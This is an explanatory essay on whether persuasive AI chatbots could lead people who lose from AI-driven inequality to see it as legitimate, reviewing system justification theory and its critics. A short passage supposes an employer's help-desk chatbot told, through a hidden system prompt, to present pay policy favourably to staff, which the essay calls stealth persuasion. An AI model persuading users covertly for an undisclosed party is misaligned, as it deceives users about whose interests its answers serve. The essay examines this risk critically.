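# Could Persuasive AI Make Extreme Inequality Feel Legitimate to Those Who Lose?

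## What it means for the losers to find inequality legitimate

Perceived legitimacy is a person's belief that a social or economic arrangement is rightful. Social scientists study it because people who hold that belief tend to follow the arrangement's rules out of a sense of obligation, with little need for threats or rewards. Some people at the bottom of unequal societies think those societies are fair, and psychologists have long disagreed about how many do and why. In experiments, talking with a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to produce text, can change a person's political opinions. If AI also makes societies much more unequal, chatbots might help persuade the people who lose out that the inequality is fair.

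Suppose an insurance company hands most of its claims work to AI. A claims handler there takes a 20% pay cut while the owners' shares triple in value, and she asks a chatbot whether that is fair. The chatbot might answer that the owners risked their money and that customers now pay less. It might point out that she had no say in how the company divided the savings, and quite possibly it would do some of both.

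### Four attitudes that are easy to confuse

The claims handler finds the arrangement legitimate if she believes that the owners are entitled to their gains and that the company did her no wrong, even if she dislikes the outcome. She acquiesces if she thinks the split is wrong but goes along with it because she needs the wages or sees no better option. She is satisfied if she thinks things are going well, for herself or for the country. Her view on whether the government should redistribute income is an attitude toward policy. She can hold any of these attitudes without the others.

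Acquiescence is the hardest response to interpret because it looks just like consent from the outside. The sociologist Bottero (2019) argues in *Why do people put up with inequality?* that compliance reveals very little about whether people support the arrangements they comply with. People may go along because others expect it of them, because they are saving their effort for a different struggle, or because each of them calculates that everyone else will carry on as before. Such compliance can end quickly when circumstances change. Political scientists also measure acquiescence and legitimacy separately. *Why do people accept public policies they oppose?* (Gibson, Caldeira and Spence, 2005) used an experiment within a US national survey to test whether an institution's legitimacy makes people acquiesce in its unwelcome decisions. The legitimacy of an institution is also different from the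 legitimacy of inequality. A person can accept a parliament's right to set taxes and still think the resulting distribution of wealth is unjust.

Surveys have separate questions for most of this. The European Social Survey's *ESS Round 9 Source Questionnaire* (2018) covers fairness, satisfaction and redistribution. In *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020) asked 12,788 people in 30 countries, most of them students, a different set of questions, including some on what they do about inequality.

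| Attitude | Typical item | Survey | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived legitimacy | "are differences in wealth in [country] unfairly small, fair, or unfairly large?" | European Social Survey | Someone can call the gap fair and their own pay unfairly low |
| Perceived legitimacy | Disagreement that group differences in power and status are "illegitimate" or "unfair" | Brandt and colleagues | Which groups the respondent has in mind |
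| Acquiescence, in part | "I don't do anything to change the current differences in power and status" | Brandt and colleagues | Whether the reason is approval, fear or habit |
| Satisfaction | "how satisfied are you with the present state of the economy" | European Social Survey | A boom can please people who think its proceeds unfairly shared |
| Opposition to redistribution | Disagreement that "The government should take measures to reduce differences in income levels" | European Social Survey | The respondent may distrust the government more than the rich |

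No single survey question measures acquiescence, so a researcher has to combine answers to find people who call the wealth gap unfair and also report doing nothing about it. The European survey's question about how much say the political system gives "people like you" can help explain the inaction, but does not measure it. The same survey separates objections to low pay at the bottom from objections to high pay at the top, which a general question combines. Interviewers tell respondents what the top and bottom tenths of full-time employees earn, then ask about each group in turn.

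Researchers often cite a result on one of these attitudes as evidence about another. Zmerli reports in *Income Inequality in the Minds of Citizens* that perceptions of inequality have no firm link to preferences for redistribution or to political behaviour, and suspects this is partly because the usual survey question asks whether income differences are "too large", not whether they are fair. Labels can also hide this problem. Brandt and colleagues grouped four measures as perceived legitimacy, all of which earlier researchers had used for that purpose: a general scale with items such as "In general, I find society to be fair", trust in government, confidence in seven institutions including the army and the banks, and the two items on power and status. The four correlate moderately, but only the last is directly about inequality. A citizen who trusts the courts and the army could score high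 on the confidence measure and still think the distribution of wealth is disgraceful.

A similar difficulty affects the economic system justification scale, a standard measure of how much people defend or rationalise existing economic arrangements as fair. *Does Inequality Beget Inequality?* (2017) used a 15-item version in its American survey experiments. One item, "Economic positions are legitimate reflections of people's achievements", is directly about legitimacy. Others are "It is virtually impossible to eliminate poverty" and "There is no point in trying to make incomes more equal." Someone who hates the system and has given up on changing it would agree with both of these. A chatbot that convinced people that nothing can change would therefore raise their scores on this scale, even if it made them resigned to inequality without persuading them that it was legitimate.

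### How a chatbot comes to give one answer rather than another

Developers first train an LLM on a vast body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. At that stage, it can continue a manifesto for equality as readily as a defence of inherited wealth. Post-training narrows this range. Developers supply examples of good answers, people or other AI systems grade the model's attempts, and further training makes the highly graded kinds of answer more likely. Whoever writes the grading rules therefore influences whether the claims handler gets a survey of rival theories of fair pay, a defence of markets or a refusal to take sides. The business that offers the chatbot can also steer it with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions for every conversation that users usually do not see. Her employer could use the same model for a staff help desk and instruct it to present the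 company's pay policy favourably. Default answers, meaning those a chatbot gives when nobody has instructed it to persuade, can also favour one side, since the training text and the grading rules may do so.

Persuasion changes a person's mind by offering reasons that the person can examine and reject. Manipulation bypasses that examination, for instance by deceiving the person, exploiting fear or loneliness, or hiding whose interests a message serves. Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line, and the help desk is a borderline case. Everything it tells the claims handler about the owners' risk might be true, but she does not know that her employer ordered the argument. This is stealth persuasion, in which the AI argues for a position during ordinary use and nobody tells the user. In overt persuasion, the AI argues openly. Both can raise perceived legitimacy, but a rise does not by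 itself show that anyone fooled her, because she may have heard a good argument.

### Reading the size of an effect

Researchers calculate a message's persuasive effect by comparing people who received it with a comparison group who did not. If 30 in 100 people in the comparison group call the wealth gap fair, against 36 in 100 after a conversation with a chatbot, the effect is 6 percentage points, which can also be reported as a 20 percent increase. Other studies ask for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and report the difference between the two groups' averages in points. An effect of 6 points on that scale could mean that everyone's answer changed slightly or that a few people's answers changed a lot.

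The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. Researchers divide an effect by it to compare results from different scales. The same number of standard deviations can be a different number of points on each scale, so judging whether an effect is large requires knowing which unit a study uses. In *Does Inequality Beget Inequality?*, 333 Americans averaged 0.566 on the economic system justification scale, which runs from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.108. A message that raised the average to 0.588 would have an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 2 points in 100. On a question where opinions differ more, with a standard deviation of 30 points in 100, 0.2 standard deviations would be 6 points.

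### Why AI might widen inequality

Economists dispute the forecast that AI will make societies far more unequal. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue that earning power from human work is spread fairly widely because everyone has one brain, while people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. They cite Gini coefficients for the United States, on which 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They expect ownership of AI services to be more concentrated still. If AI replaces people in all essential tasks, income moves from wages to the owners of machines and models, and inequality rises even if the distribution of each kind of property stays the same. Their conclusion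 assumes that governments do not step in, and most of the paper surveys ways they could.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists and several other groups. Based on their own expectations about AI, most economists predicted growth and employment close to recent trends. On average, they gave a 14 percent probability to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The survey closed in February 2026, so that figure reflects how AI looked then. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median economist expects the richest tenth of Americans to hold 75 percent of national wealth in 2030 under the rapid scenario and 80 percent in 2050, a share they last held in 1939. Morningstar, an investment research company,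 puts their share today at about 71.2 percent, so even under the rapid scenario they would gain only about nine percentage points over a quarter of a century. Atkinson (2026), in *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality*, rejects the prediction that AI will sharply increase inequality, arguing that it depends on far-fetched assumptions about monopolies, mass job loss and winner-take-all markets.

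Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, describe a loop that could make such a change hard to reverse. Concentrated wealth gives elites more political influence, which weakens democracy and makes it less able to restrain inequality. They also expect inequality to cause public discontent. Persuasive AI could reduce that discontent by convincing the losers that the outcome is rightful, while the wealthy would keep their influence.

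### What would have to be true

Persuasive AI makes extreme inequality feel legitimate to those who lose by it only if six conditions hold. Different people doubt different ones.

1. The disadvantaged, meaning those who do worse than others under the arrangement, are open to believing it rightful. System justification theorists think people have a motive to defend even systems that disadvantage them, whereas Brandt and colleagues found that people who place themselves low on the social ladder see the system as less legitimate than those who place themselves high.
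2. Someone or something supplies the message. It could be a government, an employer or a chatbot's default answers, with no plan behind them. Some argue that AI makes justifications of inequality so cheap that its beneficiaries will order them in bulk, and others that AI will make inequality harder to justify, in part because the same chatbots can explain the case against it.
3. People meet the message and attend to it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) locates the main obstacle here. It contains an estimate of $48 to $74 per voter persuaded by LLM, against $100 for traditional campaigning, together with the judgement that campaigns could not yet get enough people into such conversations for the threat to be substantial. It also contains a prediction that the risk will grow as more people use chatbots.
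4. Their beliefs move. AI conversations do shift opinions in experiments, but sceptics can point to studies in which people learned about rising inequality and their view of the system stayed put, as in two of the smaller experiments of *Does Inequality Beget Inequality?*
5. The change lasts. Those who doubt that experimental results carry over to ordinary life expect it to fade, particularly for someone who sees a smaller pay packet every month.
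6. The change reaches legitimacy. A chatbot might talk the claims handler out of supporting a wealth tax and leave her as convinced as ever that the owners do not deserve their fortune. Zmerli's finding that perceptions of inequality and policy preferences are only loosely connected is a reason to doubt that one stands in for the other.

If one condition is only weakly met, the total effect is smaller, even when the others are strongly met. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a conversation raises belief in the fairness of the wealth gap by 6 points on a 100-point scale, one in ten disadvantaged people has such a conversation, and a third of the change remains after a year. The average among all disadvantaged people then rises by 6 × 0.1 × 1/3, or 0.2 points, too little for an ordinary survey to detect. If nine in ten have the conversation, the rise is 1.8 points. Repeated conversations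 could add to that or could stop working after the first few. The conditions also affect one another, since the people who ask a chatbot about fair pay and trust its answers may already have been the readiest to accept the owners' case.

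## The view that people are motivated to defend systems that disadvantage them

In 1994 the social psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed that people at the bottom of a society, like those at the top, are motivated to defend existing arrangements as fair. They called this system justification. The idea grew out of a term paper Jost wrote for Banaji's seminar at Yale, as he recalls in *A quarter century of system justification theory* (2019). It began as an attempt to explain why some people look down on their own group and admire the one above it. Social identity theory, then the leading account of prejudice, explained why people favour their own group but had more trouble with this pattern. Jost also wondered why some women feel they deserve lower salaries than men, and why poor people often oppose redistributing wealth.

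Marxists had already called this false consciousness, meaning false beliefs that help keep the people who hold them oppressed. They mostly attributed it to ruling groups' power to spread ideas. Jost and Banaji added a psychological cause. In Jost's words, even members of disadvantaged groups "want to believe that the existing social system is legitimate and justified."

Critics accept that people absorb such beliefs from parents, schools and newspapers, but doubt that people are motivated to hold them. If the belief were only a habit, hearing the system criticised should weaken it or make no difference, whereas someone with a motive to believe should respond by defending the system harder. Jost counts 38 experiments published between 2005 and 2017 in which a threat to the system had that effect. In many of them, participants read that their country was deteriorating. He adds that people stop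 reacting defensively if they can first affirm that the system is good, as one would expect if doing so had already satisfied their need to believe it. The count leaves out any experiments that failed and went unpublished, and some of the effects appeared in only part of the sample. In one British experiment, reading about national decline increased system justification only among participants who had also read conspiracy theories.

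### Three needs, and why they conflict with self-interest

Jost first argued that people defend systems that disadvantage them because doing so comforts them. He later accepted that this explanation was incomplete because, as the social theorist Jon Elster had argued, the benefits of an illusion do not explain why anyone has it. Jost and his colleagues then proposed three underlying needs: an epistemic need for certainty, an existential need for security and a relational need to share a view of reality with other people. In a summary for general readers, Jost describes the relational need as a desire to feel "connected to mainstream society."

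Suppose the claims handler whose pay fell by 20% decides the cut was unjust. She then has to question much else she took for granted about her employer. If she complains, she may lose her job, and colleagues who have accepted the cut may find her tiresome. She avoids all of this if she believes the cut was fair.

Some of the evidence for the needs comes from experiments that raise or lower them. Jost reports that time pressure, distraction and alcohol all make people more sympathetic to conservative positions, as do reminders of death and terrorism. In a survey by Hennes and colleagues, people with a greater fear of death, a stronger desire to share others' reality and less enjoyment of thinking were more likely to defend the economic system. Many of these studies use conservatism as a stand-in for system justification, but the two are more closely related in some places than in others. Their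 correlation was 0.71 among students at one Swedish university but slightly negative in a French national sample, perhaps because equality is part of France's official creed.

The owners of the insurance company can satisfy all three needs by believing the system is fair, because that belief implies that they and people like them deserve their money. For the claims handler, the same belief implies that she and her colleagues deserve less, so it conflicts with her wish to think well of herself and her group. Jost therefore does not expect the disadvantaged to defend the system most strongly, and complains that critics keep attributing that view to him. He finds it remarkable that they defend it as much as they do. When Azevedo, Jost and Rothmund surveyed 1,500 Americans before the 2016 election, people with higher incomes scored higher on measures of system justification, but income accounted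 for only about 3 to 4 percent of the differences between respondents. If self-interest determined these beliefs, the scores of rich and poor should have differed far more.

### Dissonance

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with their actions, and they can reduce it by changing a belief. Someone who works hard in an economy that disadvantages her might therefore decide that the economy is fair. Jost quotes the political scientist Robert Lane, who concluded from interviews with blue-collar workers that it hurt them less to believe they were "correctly placed by a just society" than to believe they were victims of an unjust one.

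This reasoning leads to the theory's boldest prediction, that the people who suffer most under a system should defend it most because they have the most discomfort to remove. *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance* (Jost, Pelham and colleagues, 2003) tested this prediction with five national surveys in the United States. Poorer respondents were more likely than richer ones to agree that people will only work hard if pay is very unequal, and more than 80 percent of the poorest group agreed. Low-income respondents and African Americans were also more likely than others to call economic inequality legitimate and necessary, and to support limits on the right to criticise the government. Low-income Latinos trusted government officials more than high-income Latinos did.

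Some of these questions are only distantly related to whether people think inequality is legitimate. A person can want to restrict criticism of the government, or trust officials, and still think the rich have too much. Even the question about pay is about incentives, and someone who thinks large pay differences are useful may also think current ones are several times too large. The finding on whether people see inequality as legitimate and necessary is the most relevant, but a survey taken at a single time cannot show that dissonance caused their answers.

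The psychologist Mark Brandt later named the bold prediction the status-legitimacy hypothesis, and found little support for it when he tested it on a larger scale. More recent results are mixed. *Finding (dis)advantaged system justifiers* (Kesberg, 2023) found that 24 percent of 5,157 respondents in four European countries belonged to a subgroup in which lower status went with more system justification, and 33 percent to one in which the reverse held. Jost now says that he never regarded dissonance as the main cause of system justification. The rest of the theory can still hold if the prediction is wrong, since people may have a motive to defend the system even if the poorest do not have the strongest one.

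### Powerlessness and dependence

Whether people defend a system that disadvantages them may depend less on their income than on whether they feel able to do anything about their situation. Van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues (2015) reported five studies of this idea in *A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification*. In a nationally representative sample of US employees, those who depended more on their job financially saw their supervisor as more legitimate. In a second study, people who generally felt powerless saw the economic system as more legitimate.

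Neither result shows which is the cause and which is the effect. For example, employees with fair supervisors may stay long enough to become dependent on them. So the researchers also tried to make people feel powerless. Krakovsky (2015) describes one experiment in which some participants wrote about a time when they felt powerless, while the others were put into a powerful frame of mind. All then saw statistics on inequality, such as the claim that the richest 1 percent of Americans own as much as the bottom 90 percent combined. For each gap, they read one explanation that blamed the system and another that pointed to the choices or failings of the people who lose out. The powerless group was more likely to choose the explanation that excused the system. Robb Willer, one of the researchers, told Krakovsky that for people who feel unable to change their circumstances, "rationalizing them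 may feel like the only thing to do."

In this theory, being poor is different from feeling powerless. Willer and his colleagues expect a poor person who feels powerful, perhaps because she belongs to a strong union, to oppose the system. Van der Toorn's *The legitimation of inequality* also summarises earlier work in which people saw an authority as more legitimate when they depended on it, beyond any effect of fair procedures and favourable decisions.

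A small attempt to repeat the result failed. Morinaga, Higashi and colleagues (2019), in *A sense of power and system justification*, found almost no correlation (0.08) between a sense of power and system justification among 91 Japanese students. They then asked 53 students to recall having power over someone or being under someone else's power. The two groups scored nearly the same on system justification, 3.42 and 3.47 on a six-point scale. However, with about 26 people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large effect, so the original finding still needs a larger test. The students' answers to different questions on the scale were also not very consistent with one another.

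### Making peace with what seems inescapable

People also rationalise arrangements they expect to be stuck with. Laurin, Shepherd and Kay (2010), in *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo*, ran three experiments on what happens when leaving becomes difficult. In one, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System*, 28 Canadian women read either that emigrating from Canada would become easier over the next few years or that it would become harder. All then read about inequality between men and women in Canada, including the claim that men's starting salaries were 20% higher. Those told that emigrating would become harder were less likely to blame the inequality on a systemic problem with their country.

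Emigration rules have nothing to do with starting salaries, so learning about them should not have changed the women's view of the pay gap. If the result holds, it is good evidence for a motive, but 14 people per group is a very small sample. The researchers found a similar result with students and their university. The study also measured only how the Canadian women explained the gap, not whether they thought it was fair, although people who blame no one for a gap may find it easier to accept.

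Jost cites a larger-scale example from Laurin, who found that Americans, Democrats as well as Republicans, judged Donald Trump's election more favourably a week after the 2017 inauguration than a week before. Little had changed in between except that Trump had taken office. The same process can help to bring a system down. Many Eastern Europeans tolerated or outwardly supported communist rule for decades, but that support vanished quickly when the system began to look doomed in 1989. Jost argues that once people expect a change of regime, many start to justify the new one. Some of the earlier support may have been only acquiescence, which would make its collapse less surprising.

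### Poor but happy

Inequality can also seem fair to people who believe that everyone gets something. Complementary stereotypes give each group its own virtues and failings. For example, they cast the poor as happy or honest and the rich as clever but lonely. A person who believes this can think that good things in general are spread fairly equally, even when money is spread very unequally.

If such stereotypes help justify the system, people should rely on them more when the system is under threat. Jost and colleagues tested this in Israel in 2005 with Ashkenazi Jews, the higher-status group, and Sephardic Jews, the lower-status group. Some participants read that Israeli society was deteriorating and others that it was functioning well. After reading the bad news, participants from both groups more strongly stereotyped Ashkenazim as intelligent and ambitious and Sephardim as friendly and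 traditional. In a similar American experiment, Kay, Jost and Young found that reading about national decline led people to judge the powerful as more intelligent and independent, but less happy.

People at the bottom may accept a flattering stereotype more easily than an insulting one. Becker and Wright exposed young women in Germany to "benevolent" justifications of sexism, which praise women while keeping them subordinate. The women reported more positive feelings, saw relations between the sexes as fairer, and became less willing to join collective action on behalf of women.

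### Preference for higher-status groups

*Moderators of Intergroup Evaluation in Disadvantaged Groups* (Essien, Calanchini and Degner, 2021) looked for the pattern that first prompted the theory, people preferring a higher-status group to their own. It analysed answers from 715,721 visitors to a research website in 14 countries. All of them belonged to a disadvantaged group, such as older people, Black people or gay people. The visitors said which group they preferred and how warmly they felt toward each. They also took the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly a person can pair each group with good and bad words. Someone who is faster when "young" goes with "good" gets a score in favour of the young. Jost and his colleagues had predicted that preference for the higher-status group would show up more on this test than in what people said openly, because people feel pressure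 to express pride in their own group.

On average, that is what happened. The average preference for the higher-status group on the speeded test was 0.43 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about two in three people preferred that group. When people stated their preference directly, the average was 0.02, or effectively none, and on the warmth ratings they favoured their own group by 0.20. Results varied enormously around these averages, however, as the American samples show. In the table, positive numbers mean that members preferred the higher-status group, and negative numbers mean that they preferred their own.

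| Disadvantaged group in the US | Speeded test | Stated preference |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 55 and over | 1.06 | 0.04 |
| People with disabilities | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Overweight people | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Dark-skinned people | 0.27 | −0.21 |
| Black people | −0.09 | −0.76 |
| Gay and lesbian people | −0.30 | −0.62 |
| Jewish people, compared with Christians | −0.90 | −2.06 |

Gay people and religious minorities consistently preferred their own group, although other visitors to the site did not. Essien and colleagues write that the current theory does not easily explain this.

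The role of ideology is also less clear than the theory suggests. The theory predicts that conservative members of disadvantaged groups will prefer the higher-status group more than other members do. They did, but the correlation was only about 0.08, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the differences between individuals. The link was stronger across whole samples, where average conservatism accounted for about 20 percent of the differences on the speeded test. It disappeared once the researchers took stigma into account, which they measured by the scores of people outside the group. Outsiders' scores on the speeded test alone accounted for 71 percent of the differences between samples. Overweight people, for example, tend to associate thinness with goodness about as much as everyone around them does.

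This could mean that members of stigmatised groups have come to accept a low opinion of themselves, as Jost and Banaji proposed. But Essien and colleagues also consider that the test may pick up associations common in the surrounding culture, which people know without believing. If so, the results could be explained without a motive to defend the system. The visitors were volunteers, and none of the eight comparisons was between rich and poor. Jost cites smaller studies in which poor people implicitly favoured the rich. But associating wealth with good words is different from believing that the wealthy are entitled to what they have, so these results are only indirect evidence about whether people see economic inequality as legitimate.

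### Comfort and its price

Jost calls the emotional benefit of system justification its palliative function, meaning that it relieves distress without treating the cause. In *A Theory of System Justification* (2020), he writes that it improves people's mood and makes them more satisfied with the status quo, but less willing to protest on behalf of the disadvantaged.

In 2007, Wakslak, Jost and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to read rags-to-riches stories, in which anyone can succeed by trying hard enough. Those participants felt less distress and less moral outrage than a comparison group, and were less enthusiastic about giving time or money to help the disadvantaged. They seem to have been less enthusiastic about helping because they felt less outrage. Napier and Jost found that American conservatives reported being happier than liberals even after adjusting for income,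 partly because conservatives were more likely to believe that inequality is fair. As inequality rose in the United States over several decades, reported happiness fell more steeply among liberals than among conservatives.

System justification may also affect how large an income gap looks. *System justification makes income gaps appear smaller* reports eight studies with 4,113 participants. Some were experiments in which researchers induced a system-justifying frame of mind, and participants in that frame of mind saw identical income gaps as smaller. New statistics about inequality might have little effect on people who think this way, because they would also see the reported gaps as smaller.

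Jost and Hunyady (2005), in *Antecedents and Consequences of System-Justifying Ideologies*, conclude that endorsing the system reduces negative feelings in everyone, but goes with higher self-esteem and well-being among the advantaged and lower among the disadvantaged. A study of gay men in Chile, which Jost describes, suggests that system justification can help disadvantaged people cope with distress that it also worsens. Men who justified the system more had absorbed more hostility toward gay people, and that hostility went with more anxiety and depression. After the researchers adjusted for this hostility, the men who justified the system more were less anxious and depressed than the others.

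Justifying the system may also harm physical health. *A systematic review of motivated system justification among youth* (2024) includes work by Dover and colleagues, who found that among minority university students from poorer backgrounds, justifying the system was good for psychological health but bad for physical health. In the Japanese study by Morinaga and colleagues, however, students who justified the system more were no more satisfied with their lives.

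### What follows for persuasive AI

If the theory is right, people who lose from inequality already have some motivation to believe it is fair before anyone tries to persuade them. Jost argues that communication from elites meets existing psychological needs, so that "system-justifying messages find their audiences and vice versa." Applying the theory to chatbots is an inference, because Jost wrote this several years before LLM chatbots came into general use, and the experiments behind the theory used surveys, writing tasks and short texts rather than conversations with an AI.

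For example, a chatbot could offer the claims handler certainty by telling her exactly why her pay fell. It could make the outcome seem inevitable by saying that no company can resist automation, or comfort her with the thought that the owners have money but no time for their children. Each of these answers matches a need or a mechanism in the theory, and none requires her to think very highly of the owners. People who feel powerless and depend on others for their income should be the most receptive. If AI takes over much of the work and leaves people dependent on a few companies or on government payments, there could be many more people in that position, regardless of what chatbots say.

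The theory also gives reason to expect people to resist a sudden rise in inequality, because they are motivated to defend the existing system and such a rise would change it. Blanchar and Eidelman found that people supported capitalism more when they thought of it as longstanding, and a distribution of wealth that AI had created in five years would have no such history. People might at first defend the old distribution and accept the new one only when it looked permanent. Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also increase support for redistribution. If a chatbot convinced the claims handler that a large tax on AI profits was certain to pass, she might come to see the tax as fair through the same mechanism.

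## The view that the disadvantaged mostly doubt the system

In most large surveys, low-status people approve of the social system less than high-status people. That contradicts the status-legitimacy hypothesis, the prediction that low-status people will approve more, at least under some conditions. Psychologists keep testing this prediction because it distinguishes system justification theory from its rivals. If people only defend systems that serve them or their group, high-status people should always approve more. A society where low-status people approved more would be strong evidence that they have some other motive for defending the system.

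### What large surveys have found

Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, used two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey, covering 151,794 people in total. In most of his comparisons, low-status people saw the system as less legitimate than high-status people did, or status made practically no difference. The original theory held that dissonance leads disadvantaged people to see the system as more legitimate. This effect should therefore have been strongest in very unequal countries and in countries with extensive civil liberties, where people who fail to protest cannot blame fear. Brandt found weak evidence for this at best, and some evidence against it. However, his measures of legitimacy mostly concerned trust in institutions, not inequality.

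In their later 30-country study, Brandt and colleagues used measures that went beyond trust in institutions. Respondents placed themselves on a ten-rung ladder, with the most money, the most education and the most respected jobs at the top. On a scale from 0 to 100, people on the top rung rated the system about 15 points more legitimate than people on the bottom rung. The relationship was positive in all 30 countries.

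The researchers then tested eight hypotheses about what might lead low-status people to approve of the system more than high-status people do. For example, low-status people might do so if they identified weakly with their social class, had low self-esteem, or believed they were helping to keep inequality in place. Under some conditions the gap in approval became too small to detect, but it never reversed. Brandt and colleagues also count *A Comparison of Social Dominance Theory and System Justification*, a survey of 14,936 people in 19 countries, among the studies that do not support the hypothesis that low-status people defend the system more.

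Since the 30-country sample was mostly students, the researchers acknowledge that people at a homeless shelter or soup kitchen might have answered differently. Still, 34 percent of respondents placed themselves below the middle of the ladder. A more serious problem is that the ladder measures how people feel about their position. A grievance may lead someone both to rank herself low and to call the system unfair, so the two answers could be correlated even if actual poverty made no difference.

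Valdes, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-cultural test of competing hypotheses about system justification*, surveyed 24,009 members of an online panel in 42 countries and asked about household income and education as well as position on the ladder. Respondents also rated four statements, such as "Everyone in my country has a fair shot at wealth and happiness." In every country, people who placed themselves higher on the ladder again approved more of the system. Life satisfaction accounted for about 28 percent of that relationship, because people who rank themselves higher tend to be happier with their lives, and happier people tend to think better of the system. The survey took place only once, so it cannot show which of these comes first.

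People with more income and education also approved more on average, but only slightly. Income, education, age and gender together accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in approval, whereas differences between countries accounted for about 17 percent. In some countries, including Peru, Panama, Venezuela, Pakistan, Morocco, South Africa and Kenya, people with lower income or education approved more. Valdes and colleagues suggest that poor people may accept a powerful system that has recently reduced poverty and to which they see no alternative. This does not fit Venezuela well, since its economy was collapsing at the time. Party loyalty may be a better explanation there, because the governing party had long relied on poorer voters. Across the 42 countries, people on the left and right approved of the system more when their own side governed.

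### Whether extreme inequality reverses the pattern

*Objective and Subjective Socioeconomic Status as Sources of Status-Legitimacy Effect* (Buchel, Luijkx and Achterberg, 2021) provides the best large-scale evidence for the hypothesis. It uses surveys of almost 50,000 people in 28 countries, conducted in 1992, 1999 and 2009. Interviewers asked respondents what they thought people in various jobs earn and ought to earn. The researchers then divided the ideal pay each respondent gave for government ministers and company heads by the ideal pay they gave for shop assistants and unskilled workers. This ratio shows how large a pay gap the respondent considered legitimate, so it measures beliefs about inequality much more directly than trust in institutions does.

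On average, people who were richer or placed themselves higher on the ladder accepted larger pay gaps. But Buchel and colleagues found that the difference between rich and poor people's views depended on how unequal their country was. In the most unequal countries, poorer respondents were more likely than richer ones to agree that large income differences are necessary for prosperity, and less likely to say that income differences were too large. They concluded that the original hypothesis was right about such countries.

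Owuamalam, Caricati and colleagues (2025) plotted the patterns in the same data in *Re-Examining Buchel et al.'s (2021) Test of the Status Legitimacy Hypothesis*. They found that high-status people often approved more than low-status people even in very unequal countries, although inequality sometimes narrowed the gap. It is easy to mistake a narrower gap for a reversed one. Suppose rich people's approval is 20 points higher than poor people's in an equal country and 5 points higher in an unequal one. A statistical test would correctly detect that inequality changes the relationship, but the rich would still approve more in both countries. Several of the researchers had developed a rival to Jost's theory, so they were not neutral, but neither side disputes that the gap can narrow.

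Two details of the original analysis suggest that people may be slow to accept fortunes made from AI. When respondents named ideal salaries, the gap between rich and poor respondents narrowed for ministers' pay but not for company heads' pay. People who placed themselves low on the ladder seemed to accept long-standing inequality more readily than a recent rise. People with low incomes, however, did not resist a recent rise in the same way. Where inequality had risen, rich and poor differed less over whether income differences were too large.

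Whether disadvantaged people doubt the system may also depend on which hierarchy they are judging. In a New Zealand survey of 6,162 people, which Buchel and colleagues discuss, Asian and Pacific Islander respondents rated relations between ethnic groups as fairer than European respondents did, even though their own groups had lower status. They did not think better of the political system as a whole, and Māori supported it least. The survey's researchers had predicted that people would defend only the specific hierarchy that disadvantages them, but Buchel and colleagues did not find that pattern for pay. Many Asian and Pacific respondents may also have been comparing New Zealand's ethnic relations with those somewhere else they had lived.

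### What Jost's theory requires

Jost replies that the disadvantaged need only have some motive to endorse the system, not a stronger one than the rich have. He opens *Précis for A Theory of System Justification* (2021) with Etienne de la Boétie, a 16th-century French law student who asked why whole nations submit to a tyrant "who has no other power than the power they give him". Their submission would still need explaining even if the tyrant's friends were more loyal than his victims.

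Jost has sometimes made a stronger claim. Valdes and colleagues quote a 2004 paper in which he and his co-authors described the most disadvantaged people as "the most likely to support, defend, and justify existing social systems". A year earlier, he and other colleagues had called this the strongest form of their hypothesis, which implies weaker forms. Critics had good reason to test the strong form, and it has not held up as a general rule.

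The weaker claim has not been refuted, but it is harder to test with surveys. If winners approve of the system more than losers do, as self-interest predicts, the result fits both Jost's theory and its rivals. His case for a separate motive then rests mainly on experiments in which people defend the system more strongly after someone threatens it or makes them feel powerless.

### Explaining endorsement without a special motive

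Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin, Russell Spears and other social psychologists accept that some disadvantaged people endorse the system, but think they can explain this without assuming a motive to defend the system. Their social identity model of system attitudes builds on social identity theory, which holds that people want to think well of the groups they belong to. *Addressing Evidential and Theoretical Inconsistencies in System-Justification Theory*, which introduced the model, gives three explanations.

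One explanation is that people are describing reality accurately. In *A social identity model of system attitudes (SIMSA)*, Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues (2023) give the example of secretaries who acknowledge that their company's directors earn more and rank higher than they do. Denying this would be unrealistic, and the secretaries can admit it without wanting it to stay that way. But knowing that a ranking exists is different from thinking it is rightful. In the example, everyone in the company already considers the difference in salaries fair, and the need for accuracy does not explain how they came to think so.

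Another explanation is that disadvantaged people defend the system out of pride in a larger group, such as their nation. The claims handler who took a pay cut might resent how her company treats its staff but still defend the American economy, because she is a proud American and takes criticism of the economy as criticism of her country.

People may also endorse the system because they hope that they or their group will rise within it. This fits one of the clearest results from Brandt and colleagues. Among low-status people, those who thought it was easy to get ahead saw the system as more legitimate, while those who thought differences in power and status would be hard to change saw it as less legitimate. If people generally accepted whatever they could not escape, those who expected little change should have seen the system as more legitimate. However, the researchers measured expectations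 of change with just two questions, and the answers to them were only loosely related.

Valdes (2025), in *Across borders and time*, followed New Zealanders through their 2023 general election to compare the hope explanation with Jost's. People's endorsement of the system generally followed their own and their group's interests, as the social identity model predicts. But among disadvantaged people whose side had lost, a sense that the system was under threat explained continued endorsement better than optimism about the future did, which supports Jost's explanation for this group.

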